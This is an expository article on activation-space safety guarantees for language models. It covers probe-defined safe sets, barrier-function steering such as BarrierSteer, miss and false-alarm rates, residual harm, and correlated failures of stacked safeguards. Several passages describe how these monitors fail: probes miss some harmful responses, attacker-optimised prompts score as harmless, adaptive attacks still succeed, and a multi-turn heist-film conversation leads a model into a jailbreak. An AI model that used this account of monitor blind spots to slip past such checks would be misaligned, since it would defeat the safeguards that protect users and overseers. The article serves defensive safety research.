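# Probe error rates and the limits of activation-space safety guarantees for language models

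## What a probe-defined safe set is and what invariance proves

An activation-space safety guarantee is a mathematical statement about a language model's internal states as it generates text. A developer trains a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish internal states that accompany harmless text from those that accompany harmful text. During generation, a controller adjusts the states to keep them in the region the probe accepts, and a theorem from control theory shows that they stay there under certain assumptions. The theorem does not guarantee that the text is harmless, because probes make errors and some accepted states lead to harmful text.

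### Tokens, hidden states and probes

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) describe this process as a dynamical system, a rule that updates a state over time. The model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule picks one token, either the most probable one or a random draw. The system appends that token to the text and repeats the process.

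The model's layers turn the text into probabilities. At each layer and token position, the model computes a vector of numbers called the hidden state, or activation. In Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, this vector has 1,536 entries. The hidden state reflects the prompt and everything written up to that position, so even at a harmless-looking word it can carry evidence about the response as a whole. Steering means changing hidden states while the model writes.

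A probe is a function b that takes a hidden state h and returns a score. A linear probe computes b(h) = w·h + c: it multiplies each entry of h by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The states that score at or above a threshold τ then form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. A nonlinear probe puts a small neural network in place of the weighted sum, and its boundary can bend. The networks that Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, trained for Qwen2-1.5B have five layers and about 5.9 million parameters each. For either kind of probe,

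C = {h : b(h) ≥ τ}

is the probe-defined safe set. "Safe" here means that the score is high enough, and nothing more.

### Counting a probe's errors

Measuring a probe's errors requires a judge, either a person or a separate classifier, to label each finished response as harmful or harmless from its text. Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts without any intervention, and the probe scores each response at its last token. The counts below are invented.

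| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accepts, b(h) ≥ τ | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Probe flags, b(h) < τ | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The miss rate β is the share of harmful cases that the probe accepts (10 of 100, or 10%). The false-alarm rate φ is the share of harmless cases that it flags (45 of 900, or 5%). The base rate π is the share of all cases that would be harmful without intervention (100 of 1,000, or 10%). Together with the total number of cases, these three rates determine every count in the table. An accepted response can still be harmful, as are 10 of the 865 accepted here, or about 1.2%.

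A fourth quantity, the residual harm rate, is the share of all cases that still end in harmful text when the safeguard is running. If the safeguard blocked every flagged response, this rate would be 10 in 1,000. A steering method rewrites flagged responses instead of blocking them, so its residual harm rate can't be calculated from the table alone.

### Forward invariance and the barrier condition

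A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts inside it stays inside. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) follows the usual convention in control theory and calls a set safe exactly when it is forward invariant. This is a second technical meaning of "safe" and, like the first, it does not refer to harm.

The standard way to prove invariance is to limit how fast the score can fall. Subtract the threshold from the score, so that C becomes the set where b(h) ≥ 0, and let the state move with velocity u. The score then changes at the rate ∇b(h)·u, where the gradient ∇b(h) points in the direction of steepest increase. The barrier condition is

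∇b(h)·u + αb(h) ≥ 0,

with α a positive constant. The score may fall, but no faster than α times its current value. Near the boundary the permitted rate of fall shrinks towards zero, and on the boundary the score may not fall at all. A trajectory that obeys the condition satisfies b(t) ≥ b(0)e^(−αt), so a score that starts positive stays positive. A control barrier function is a function b for which some velocity meeting the condition is always available.

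In a two-dimensional example, the hidden state is h = (h₁, h₂) and the linear probe is b(h) = 10 − 3h₁ − 4h₂, whose gradient is (−3, −4) everywhere. At (1, 1) the score is 3. Without intervention, the state would next move by u₀ = (1, 0.5) to (2, 1.5), where the score is −2 and the state is outside the safe set C. With α = 0.5, the left side of the barrier condition is −5 + 1.5 = −3.5, which is negative, so the controller must correct the move. The smallest correction is the gradient multiplied by 3.5/25, where 25 is the gradient's squared length. This gives 0.14 × (−3, −4) = (−0.42, −0.56) and a corrected velocity of (0.58, −0.06). The state now moves to (1.58, 0.94), where the score is 1.5, half its previous value and the lowest that α = 0.5 allows. If the model kept proposing the same move, the score would continue to halve at each step, to 0.75, 0.375 and so on, without reaching zero.

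That example is simple because the boundary is flat. A language model moves in discrete steps, one per token, so the condition must apply to the score after each step. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) gives a discrete condition that requires the next score to be at least (1 − αΔt) times the current one, where Δt is the step length and αΔt lies between 0 and 1. The discrete and continuous conditions agree for a linear probe but can disagree badly when the boundary is curved. For example, let b(h) = 4 − h₁² − h₂², so that C is a disc of radius 2. At (1.9, 0) the score is 0.39. A step of (0, 1) is perpendicular to the gradient, so the score's rate of change is zero and the continuous condition holds. But the step ends at (1.9, 1), which is outside C, with a score of −0.61.

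Miyaoka and Inoue avoid this problem by checking the text of each candidate directly. Their filter appends a possible next token, runs a text classifier on the result, and discards the token unless the new score is at least a fixed fraction of the old one. This requires a classifier run for every candidate. The barrier condition is also stricter than it needs to be. *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* (2026) notes that it is sufficient for invariance but not necessary.

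### BarrierSteer, step by step

BarrierSteer (Tran and colleagues) applies the barrier condition to the hidden states of ordinary open models, using a nonlinear probe as b.

Training starts from prompts, the model's responses, and one label per response. In the main experiments, the prompts come from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests and attack methods, and HarmBench's own classifier labels the responses. Tran and colleagues then copy each response's label to the hidden state at every token in the response. Running 320 harmful behaviours through nine attack methods produced about 2.75 million labelled states per model. About 100,000 of these were labelled unsafe for Llama-2-7B, but nearly 1.5 million were for Ministral-8B.

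Because the label is copied, the opening states of a harmful response enter the training set as unsafe, even though they can come from a polite sentence that a harmless response could share. Tran and colleagues answer that a hidden state summarises the prompt and the text so far, not just one innocuous word. That seems fair for states late in a response but less convincing for the first few. Either way, the score measures resemblance to states from responses that the judge called unsafe.

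BarrierSteer trains several networks b₁, …, b_K together, four by default, using a loss with two hinge terms. Each term is zero when a state is scored correctly and otherwise grows in proportion to the error. A safe state should get a non-negative score from every network, and each network that scores it negatively adds max(0, −bₖ(h)) to the loss. An unsafe state should get a score of −ε or lower from at least one network, and it adds max(0, minₖ bₖ(h) + ε). With ε = 0.1, a safe state that one network scores at −0.3 adds 0.3, and so does an unsafe state whose lowest score is 0.2. Because training minimises the total loss, some unsafe states can keep positive scores from every network if lowering those scores would add more loss elsewhere than it removes, and later stages do not correct these errors.

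The choice of loss affects steering as well as detection, because the controller needs a usable gradient. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* notes that, in planning problems, the cross-entropy loss common in classifiers saturates on confident predictions, whereas an unbounded signed score keeps a nonvanishing gradient.

During generation the controller works at layer 20. For each new token it scores the hidden state hₜ before the model picks the token. If every score clears the threshold, which Tran and colleagues set to zero, the state passes unchanged. Otherwise the controller estimates the model's own velocity as u₀ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁ and looks for the nearest velocity that satisfies the barrier condition at hₜ. For a single barrier the answer has a closed form:

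u = u₀ + λ∇b(hₜ), with λ = max(0, −(∇b(hₜ)·u₀ + αb(hₜ)) / ‖∇b(hₜ)‖²).

The model then continues from the edited state h′ₜ = hₜ₋₁ + u.

The textbook filter slows the state while it is still inside C, whereas BarrierSteer lets the score fall freely inside C and acts only on a state that has already crossed the boundary. In the two-dimensional example, it would act on the proposed state (2, 1.5), which has a score of −2. At α = 0.01, the value used in the main experiments, the correction gives a velocity of about (0.398, −0.303) and an edited state of about (1.398, 0.697), where the score is 3.02. For a single linear probe, the edited state always scores at least as high as the state before the update. This is not guaranteed for a curved probe, and Tran and colleagues state that one update may not land inside the safe set.

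With several networks the controller needs one score to steer by. Tran and colleagues merge the scores with a log-sum-exp formula,

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σₖ exp(−κbₖ(h)),

a smooth function that never exceeds the lowest of the individual scores. For scores of 0.5 and 0.2 and κ = 10, it gives 0.195. So B(h) ≥ 0 guarantees that every network accepts h. The price is a smaller safe set, and κ determines how much smaller. With four networks and κ = 100, the HarmBench setting, B lies at most 0.014 below the lowest score, which is negligible.

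In a second experiment, Tran and colleagues merged 14 barriers, one for each category of risk, and chose κ = 0.01. Taken literally, the formula lets B reach zero only if the 14 scores average at least 100 × ln 14, or about 264, but the hinge loss does not reward a network for pushing a safe state's score above zero. Unless the networks produce very large scores, hardly any state belongs to the merged safe set, so its invariance is not worth much. The merged function can still supply a good steering direction, and harmful outputs did fall in the tests.

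### What Theorem 1 establishes

Tran and colleagues prove a result about the merged set C_B = {h : B(h) ≥ 0} under two local assumptions. The first is that each barrier and the merged B are continuously differentiable, which the smooth networks satisfy by construction. The second is that, in the small neighbourhood of a single steering step, the hidden state evolves in a locally Lipschitz way (nearby states have similar velocities) and the difference hₜ − hₜ₋₁ approximates its motion well. Under these assumptions, the corrected velocity u satisfies ∇B(h)·u + αB(h) ≥ 0, so C_B is locally forward invariant. From a state inside the set, the update preserves the barrier condition, and from a state outside, the violation shrinks exponentially.

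The proof starts from the closed-form correction, which solves the minimisation exactly and therefore satisfies the inequality. If the state moves with velocity u, the inequality bounds the rate of change of B, and integrating over one step gives B(h′) ≥ B(h)e^(−α). At α = 0.01, this bound guarantees only that a violation shrinks by at least about 1% per step, so it would halve in at most about 69 tokens. The actual edits can be much larger, as the worked example shows.

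The result depends mainly on the second assumption. A hidden state jumps from token to token, so a straight line through two jumps is a rough model of where it goes next. Tran and colleagues re-estimate the line at every token and do not claim that it describes a whole response. They point out that similar local approximations have worked in diffusion models, which generate images by gradual refinement. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but relying on a local approximation makes the result weaker than full forward invariance, which covers all later times.

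Nothing in the theorem refers to text, and Tran and colleagues say plainly that BarrierSteer does not give a worst-case safety guarantee. Finite training data cannot certify every state a model might reach, and even when the state at layer 20 looks safe, the later layers and the choice of tokens can produce harmful output.

### Other barriers for language models

The closest predecessor is the Safety Polytope of Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*. They pass the hidden state through one learned layer and require the result to satisfy several linear inequalities. Each inequality defines a half-space, and the intersection is a polytope, a region with flat faces. They train on only the hidden state at the last token of each labelled text, but the controller applies the constraints at every token, including mid-response states that were absent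 from the probe's training data. To steer the model, they search for the nearest state that satisfies all the inequalities, using a few steps of an approximate solver.

Hu, Robey and Liu (2026), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, apply the idea to turns of conversation rather than tokens. A separate network builds the state from sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of whole queries and replies, instead of using the language model's hidden states. A safety predictor scores each incoming query against the conversation so far, and the system drops the query if the score indicates danger. The barrier function is the worst score over every query a user might reasonably send next. Nobody can list all of those queries, so Hu and colleagues use known attack methods to supply the worst cases. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails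 for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes current safety classifiers as coarse approximations of safe sets, without the machinery to ensure invariance across turns.

Silvestre and colleagues work with the model's internal activations but idealise the model. They treat depth as time, so that each token's vector moves through the layers as the solution of a differential equation, and they let the controller move only the first token. That token affects the last one only through attention, so the controller influences the score only indirectly, and the barrier condition has to constrain a second-order rate of change. They prove that for almost every choice of attention weights, any sufficiently smooth toxicity score can serve as a barrier, provided its gradient does not vanish on or beyond the boundary of the safe set. The resulting guarantee is a bound on the toxicity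 score. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety margin to this filter and limits its guarantees to the idealised model and the score, excluding the behaviour of a deployed system.

### Accepted, harmless and holdable states

Much of the confusion about these guarantees comes from running together three sets of states.

The accepted set is C. Anyone with the probe can check whether a state h belongs to it by computing b(h). The harmless set contains the states from which the model goes on to produce harmless text. No one can compute this set, because membership depends on the remaining layers, on tokens not yet sampled, and on the judge. Since sampling is random, the same state can lead to harmless text on one run and harmful text on another, so each state has a probability of harm, and defining the set requires a cut-off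 on that probability. The holdable set contains the states from which the controller can keep the trajectory inside C for the rest of the generation, using the corrections available to it.

Accepted states can still be harmful. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) reports a search for such failures in guardrail classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The method defines harmful regions in each classifier's representation space and then checks mathematically whether the classifier flags every point in them. Every classifier tested left some harmful points unflagged.

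A controller cannot always keep a system inside a safe set. Hu and colleagues distinguish the user-specified safe region from a smaller invariant set inside it. In one of their examples, a conversation about heist films, each reply is acceptable until a question that draws on the earlier answers gets the model to outline a robbery. The replies just before that question were safe by the user's standard, but they left the conversation in a state where one more query could lead to an unsafe reply. To keep a hidden state inside a safe set, the controller also needs a nonzero gradient and an accurate model of how the state changes. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves that a barrier in a learned state space yields an invariant set for the original system only when the error in the learned dynamics is small enough.

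An invariance theorem links the accepted set to the holdable set. Concluding that the text is harmless also requires the premise that the accepted set lies inside the harmless set. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this premise for learned barriers in reinforcement learning. Its safety bounds carry over to the physical system whenever the learned set is contained in the true safe set and the system starts inside the learned set. For a language model, each miss is a counterexample to that containment, and the invented table above contains ten misses.

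## Why the probe's misses limit what invariance can certify

Containment is a stronger condition than the argument needs. A response passes through one hidden state per token, and the controller can act as soon as the probe flags any of them. A harmful response may therefore begin with accepted states, as long as it leaves C at some point. With that allowance, the inference from "the states stay in C" to "the text is harmless" needs three premises:

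1. Coverage: without steering, every response that turns out harmful passes through at least one state outside C.
2. Enforcement: the deployed system really keeps the states in C.
3. Transfer: from a state that steering has moved into C, the model writes text as harmless as it does from states that were in C already.

Enforcement means that every state stays in C, coverage means that unsteered responses are harmless if their states stay in C, and transfer means that the same holds for steered responses. An invariance theorem applies only to enforcement.

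### Missed cases

A case is one prompt together with the model's response to it. In this section a miss is a harmful case in which the probe accepts every state from the first token to the last. The miss rate β is the share of harmful cases that are misses when no steering takes place. (The invented table in the previous section scored only the last token.)

BarrierSteer edits only the states that the probe flags, so when the probe misses a case, the model writes the same text it would have written without the safeguard. The trajectory stays in C, which is consistent with Theorem 1.

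A better controller would not help with the responses the probe misses, because it would never act on them. The textbook filter could alter some of them, because it slows a falling score while the state is still inside C. But it would do so to keep the score from falling, and the score is already wrong about these responses, so there is little reason to expect an improvement.

Tran and colleagues attribute the lack of a worst-case guarantee partly to a gap between latent safety (what the probe reads in the hidden states) and semantic safety (what the text means). One source of this gap is the architecture. The probe reads only the layer-20 vector for the current token, but the layers above also draw on the vectors of earlier tokens through attention, so the probed vector does not determine what the model writes next. Two contexts could in principle produce the same layer-20 vector and still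 lead to different text, and no probe that reads only that vector could distinguish them.

The judge's errors also limit what invariance can certify, because the classifier that labelled BarrierSteer's training responses also evaluates whether the steered responses are harmful. If it misses some kind of harm, the probe learns to classify that harm as harmless, and the evaluation counts it as harmless too. Any measured β is therefore a miss rate relative to the judge's labels.

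### The floor set by random sampling

Random sampling causes errors that no improvement to the probe can remove. Suppose the probe reads a state before the model writes its response, and sampling from that state produces harmful text with probability p. The probe gives the state one score, so it must treat all the draws alike. If p is 3% and the model reaches this state 1,000 times, accepting it produces about 30 misses and flagging it produces about 970 false alarms. The lowest possible error rate at that state is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The average of this minimum over all states is a lower bound on the total error of any probe that reads the model at that point.

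To have a miss rate of zero, a probe must flag every state with p above zero. Under plain sampling, the model gives every token some probability, so p is always above zero and the probe would have to flag everything. Many deployed systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which weakens this conclusion but does not remove the trade-off.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. With the temperature fixed at 1.0 and only the seed varying, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%. A probe applied only to the prompt reads essentially the same state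 on all of those runs.

These figures probably overstate the floor for harm. A switch from refusal to partial compliance counts as a change, and some changes come from the judge's inconsistency. Copyright requests, where people disagree about whether compliance is harmful, were also far less stable than any other category Larsen examined.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model pick its most probable token every time (greedy decoding), but its responses can still vary. In Larsen's data, between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests changed label at that setting, again partly because of the judge. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, reran 700 identical prompts with greedy decoding and got a different response 6.3% of the time. Small rounding differences, which depend on how the computer batches the prompts, can change which token the model picks when two are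 nearly tied.

The floor on the probe's error rate falls as the response grows, because each new token reduces the uncertainty about what the full response will be. At the last token almost no uncertainty remains, and any miss is the probe's own error, but by then the model has written the text. BarrierSteer reads the state before every token, so it can use new evidence as it arrives. Tran and colleagues ran their tests with greedy decoding, so their results contain little sampling error, and a deployment that samples would have more. Singh and colleagues do not include sampling in their model.

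### Enforcement and transfer

Control theory was meant to supply the enforcement premise, but its proofs do not cover deployed systems. A single BarrierSteer update can leave the state outside C. Singh and colleagues built a simulation to fit a theorem, using a toy transformer with two tokens and one attention head, and a filter that should keep the score above a fixed margin at all times. In 150 undisturbed trials, no trajectory crossed the safety boundary itself, but two (1.3%) breached the margin. The theorem assumes a controller that updates continuously, whereas the simulation holds each correction until the next time step. Singh and colleagues suspect that this caused the breaches, but have not confirmed it.

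A developer can repair enforcement by having the system score the state again after each correction and stop the response if the state is still outside C. The model would then continue writing only from states in C, though some responses would be abandoned. Coverage has no equivalent repair, because the same probe would accept the cases it missed the first time.

Transfer to steered states is harder to assess, and no invariance theorem addresses it. The probe was trained on states the model produced without steering, but steering follows the probe's gradient to states the model might never have reached. Someone trying to fool the probe would search in much the same way, so a correction can raise the score without removing whatever made the response harmful.

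Research on steering vectors, fixed directions that a developer adds to the hidden states, gives some grounds for this worry. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that adding such vectors consistently shifts the success rate of attacks, and relates this effect to the vectors' overlap with the direction that governs refusal. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes the vectors as disrupting the distribution of activations that the model learned in pretraining, which reduces fluency and general ability. These findings do not apply directly to BarrierSteer, because it computes a new correction for each state, but they show that a model can behave less safely after its activations are edited.

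The most informative evidence on BarrierSteer comes from an experiment on Gemma-2-9B, in which Tran and colleagues used the same learned barriers to decide when to intervene but varied the correction. Without any defence, 19.50% of the attack prompts produced harmful text. Adding a fixed vector whenever the barriers flagged a state reduced this only to 18.17%, deleting a fixed direction reduced it to 12.50%, and BarrierSteer's own correction reduced it to zero. None of the three methods changes a response that the barriers never flag, so BarrierSteer's zero implies that the barriers missed practically no harmful responses in this test. Nearly all the harm that remained under the other two methods must therefore have come from responses they had steered, which means that accurate detection achieved little with those corrections.

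BarrierSteer's correction did well on those prompts. But adaptive attacks, which optimise against the running defence, still succeeded 53% of the time on average on the same model, down from 70% without the defence. The success rate does not separate attacks the probe missed from attacks it detected but the correction failed to stop.

Steering can also change how the model handles harmless tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy fell from 24.94% to 12.95% under BarrierSteer's default setting, while the other three models lost less than two percentage points. Three other steering methods caused almost the same fall on Qwen2-1.5B, so the cause may be something in the shared set-up.

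### How much harm remains

All of this fits into one formula for the residual harm rate. The formula applies to a system that, like BarrierSteer, leaves a case alone if the probe accepts every state and steers it otherwise. If the model samples, the random draws are fixed in advance, so that each case has one outcome without steering. Like β, the false-alarm rate φ now refers to whole cases and is the share of harmless cases in which the probe flags at least one state. The share of steered cases that end in harmful text is q.

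Every case then belongs to one of four groups. The counts below are for 100,000 cases, with an invented base rate π of 2%, a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. For simplicity, q is 10% in both steered groups.

| Outcome without steering, and probe's verdict | Share of all cases | Cases | Still or newly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, accepted throughout | πβ | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful, flagged and steered | π(1 − β) | 1,900 | 190 |
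| Harmless, accepted throughout | (1 − π)(1 − φ) | 97,020 | 0 |
| Harmless, flagged and steered | (1 − π)φ | 980 | 98 |

Adding up the harmful outcomes gives the residual harm rate:

R = πβ + [π(1 − β) + (1 − π)φ]q.

In the example, R is 388 in 100,000, or about 0.39%. Misses account for 0.10% and steered cases for the remaining 0.29%. If the system blocks flagged responses instead of steering them, q is zero and only the 0.10% from misses remains, but 980 people with harmless requests get no answer.

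The second term cannot be negative, so R is at least πβ. However strong the proof about the hidden states, a valid certificate about the text therefore cannot guarantee a share of harmless outcomes above 1 − πβ, which is 99.9% here. It can guarantee that share only if steering never fails.

The second term is larger when q exceeds πβ/[π(1 − β) + (1 − π)φ], which is about 3.5% in the example. Above that point, a developer may gain more from better corrections than from a better probe. With q at 10%, halving the miss rate to 2.5% lowers R from 0.39% to 0.34%, while halving q to 5% instead lowers R to 0.24%.

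The β in this formula has to be measured on runs without steering. If a developer measures the miss rate with the controller running and enforcement is perfect, every state lies in C, so the probe accepts every response, including all 388 harmful ones. The measured miss rate is then 100%, however good the probe is.

It is also easy to confuse β with the harm rate among accepted cases, which is

πβ / [πβ + (1 − π)(1 − φ)].

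In the example, 100 of the 97,120 cases that got past the probe are harmful, or about 0.10%. β is the chance that a harmful case gets past the probe, which is 5%. The 0.10% looks reassuring mainly because harmful cases are rare. If the base rate rose to 20%, say because the system attracted a different group of users, the harm rate among accepted cases would rise to about 1.2% with no change in β or φ.

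### A stricter threshold

A developer could eliminate the probe's misses by raising τ until C contains only harmless states. A high enough threshold does this, because C is eventually empty. But it is difficult to find a threshold that excludes every harmful state and still accepts a useful share of the harmless ones, and to know that one has found it.

Proving that a threshold is strict enough requires a bound on the probe's largest error. Singh and colleagues prove a result of this form for a smooth stand-in that replaces a toxicity classifier. If the two scores never differ by more than η, then keeping the stand-in's score a margin ε inside its boundary keeps the original's score at least ε − η inside its own. The same reasoning would carry a guarantee from the probe to the judge if someone could bound their largest disagreement over all states. A miss rate is an average over a sample,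 so it can be low even if the probe's error is very large on some states.

Attackers search for those large errors. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, one probe separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well. But when an attacker optimised harmful prompts against the probe, they scored in the normal range for harmless prompts. A threshold strict enough to catch the optimised prompts would also have flagged much of the harmless traffic.

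Even where a stricter threshold removes the misses, it moves those cases into the steered group, where their safety depends on the transfer premise. The running example shows how little this may gain. Suppose, more favourably than in the table, that steering never makes a harmless case harmful. All 288 harmful steered responses then come from the 1,900 flagged cases that would have been harmful anyway, a failure rate of about 15%. If the threshold is made strict enough for the probe to flag everything, the system steers all 2,000 harmful cases, and at the same failure rate about 303 of them stay harmful. R falls from 0.39% to 0.30%. However, the controller now also interferes with all 98,000 harmless responses, and turning even one in a thousand of them harmful would erase the gain.

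Tran and colleagues varied α, which sets the strength of each correction, but did not test stricter thresholds. Their results suggest that stronger steering blocks more attacks but makes the model less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 1.0 cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 24.8% to 2.7%. Over the same range, refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts, rose from 29.4% to 76.9%, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 55.7% to 37.8%. Few developers would want a model that refuses three quarters of harmless prompts, and some attacks succeeded even at that setting.

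### Other safeguards

A more practical reply is that nobody relies on a probe alone. A filter on the finished text can catch both the probe's misses and steering failures, and the sampling floor does not affect it because the text already exists. This approach is usually called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows its appeal by multiplying the failure probabilities of several safeguards to get one in ten billion, which holds only if the safeguards fail independently.

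That proviso matters a great deal. When two safeguards with miss rates β₁ and β₂ examine the same cases, the share of harmful cases that both miss is

β₁β₂ + ρ√[β₁(1 − β₁)β₂(1 − β₂)],

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed use this identity to show what the usual argument for stacking safeguards takes for granted, namely that ρ is zero.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check AI agents' actions, such as database commands, before they run, and measured how often two safeguards miss the same action. Of 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked, two language-model judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both judges would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% alone, but the rules and one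 of the judges both missed only 1.3%, close to what independence predicts.

In the running example, a text filter that also misses 5% of harmful cases would let through 5 of the probe's 100 misses if the two failed independently. With a ρ of 0.43, it would let through about 46. The ceiling on the certificate rises in both cases, but by very different amounts, and the filter's 5% miss rate doesn't show which case applies. For example, Yang found that an extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, with referrals to a human counted as misses, but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through.

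It is still fairly unclear whether a probe and a text filter resemble Yang's two judges or the judge and the rules. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports somewhat encouraging results. In its tests, a probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier gave the lowest attack success rate. However, correlation across all cases is only indirect evidence about misses, because two safeguards can rank most cases differently and still fail on the same few.

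One reason to expect some overlap is that safeguards often learn from the same labels, so the probe and the text filter can inherit the same blind spot from a judge. Another is that the filters are often language models themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors coincide more when the models share a developer or a base architecture, and also when they are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that more capable models make more similar errors. If that holds for safety judgements, replacing a filter with a stronger model could lower its miss rate but also raise ρ.

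*SAGE* (2026) expresses the consequence as a bound. If some share of harmful cases defeats every layer for a common reason, adding layers cannot certify a joint miss rate below that share. If the share is 1%, for example, ten safeguards cannot certify a rate below 1%, even if all ten are excellent on every other case.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested stacks of up to seven safeguards, including two hidden-state probes, against attackers who knew the defences. Much of the overlap in the safeguards' failures came from the requests themselves, because some were easier to get past any safeguard. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, the full stack also let through more harmful responses than predicted from separate tests of its parts. Some safeguards change the prompt or the generation, so later ones receive different inputs from those they were tested on.

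## Choosing the threshold and the unit of error

A probe's miss rate β depends on the threshold τ, so the developer partly chooses the β that limits a certificate about the text. This rate also depends on whether one case is a token, a response or a whole task. Researchers commonly summarise a probe by its AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, so readers can infer very little from it about how many harmful cases the probe misses.

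### Misses against false alarms

Raising τ shrinks the safe set C, so the probe accepts fewer harmful states, which reduces misses, but also fewer harmless ones, which increases false alarms. Lowering τ does the reverse. Only a better score can reduce both rates at once. The score need not be a probability, since only its ranking of the cases matters.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate, 1 − β, against the false-alarm rate φ for every possible τ. The curve starts at (0, 0), where τ is below every score and the probe flags nothing. As τ rises, the curve climbs to (1, 1), where the probe flags everything. The curve follows the diagonal if the scores carry no information, and goes straight up the left edge and then along the top if they separate the two groups perfectly.

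The AUROC, the area under this curve, equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores lower than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the area averages over all thresholds, two probes with the same AUROC can have very different error rates at a given threshold.

Suppose probe A scores 90% of harmful cases below every harmless case and the other 10% above every harmless case. Probe B gives all harmful cases nearly the same score, which is above the scores of 10% of harmless cases and below those of the other 90%. With either probe, a random harmful case scores below a random harmless one 90% of the time.

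| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Miss rate if false alarms may not exceed 5% | 10% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate needed to hold misses to 5% | 100% | 10% |

A developer who can tolerate 5% false alarms should choose A. If misses must be held to 5%, B is the better choice, because A can't achieve that miss rate without flagging every harmless case.

Real detectors can come close to B. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors that use the internal states of four chat models to recognise prompts designed to defeat safety training. One detector compares a prompt's hidden states, layer by layer, with those of stored harmless and malicious prompts. On Llama-2, its AUROC for one family of attacks was 0.942. It caught 11.4% of those attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. On Llama-3, its AUROC for the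 same family was 0.918, and it caught 0.2% of the attacks with a threshold set for 5% false alarms.

Such small differences in φ matter because harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones. A service with a million harmless requests a day would flag 50,000 of them at φ = 5% and 10,000 at φ = 1%. With φ limited to 1%, the best internal detector in these tests, a linear probe with a mean AUROC of 0.938, caught an average of 41.6% of attacks across twelve families. Tehabsim and colleagues counted attack prompts rather than harmful responses, so these figures are not estimates of β as defined here, but they illustrate how poorly AUROC predicts detection at a strict operating point.

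### Budgets, costs and caps

A common way to choose τ is to fix a false-alarm budget α and solve

minimise β(τ) subject to φ(τ) ≤ α.

For a given probe, the answer is the strictest threshold that stays within the budget. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach.

The alternative is to put a price on each error. If a miss costs c_M and a false alarm costs c_F, the expected cost per case is

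πβc_M + (1 − π)φc_F,

and the developer picks the τ that makes it smallest. Take the running example of 100,000 cases, with a base rate of 2%, a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Suppose a stricter threshold would halve the miss rate but raise the false-alarm rate to 4%. It would prevent 50 misses and cause 2,940 extra false alarms, or about 59 per miss prevented, so the change pays only if a miss costs more than 59 times as much as a false alarm. If only 0.1% of cases were harmful, the same change would cause about 1,200 extra false alarms per miss prevented. A cost comparison therefore tolerates a higher miss rate where harm is rarer.

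Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose thresholds by weighting errors according to their type. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and they gave the heaviest weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts unrelated to cybersecurity. They also tested a system with two thresholds, in which the probe classifies prompts with very high or very low scores and a language model classifies those in between. Passing about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide.

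A safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, needs the constraint the other way round:

minimise φ(τ) subject to β(τ) ≤ β_max.

The residual harm rate is at least πβ. At a base rate π of 2%, a developer who wants misses to contribute no more than 10 harmful responses per 100,000 cases must keep the miss rate β at or below 0.5%. A false-alarm budget cannot guarantee this, because it limits only how often the system interferes with harmless users. The miss rate then depends on how the scores are distributed.

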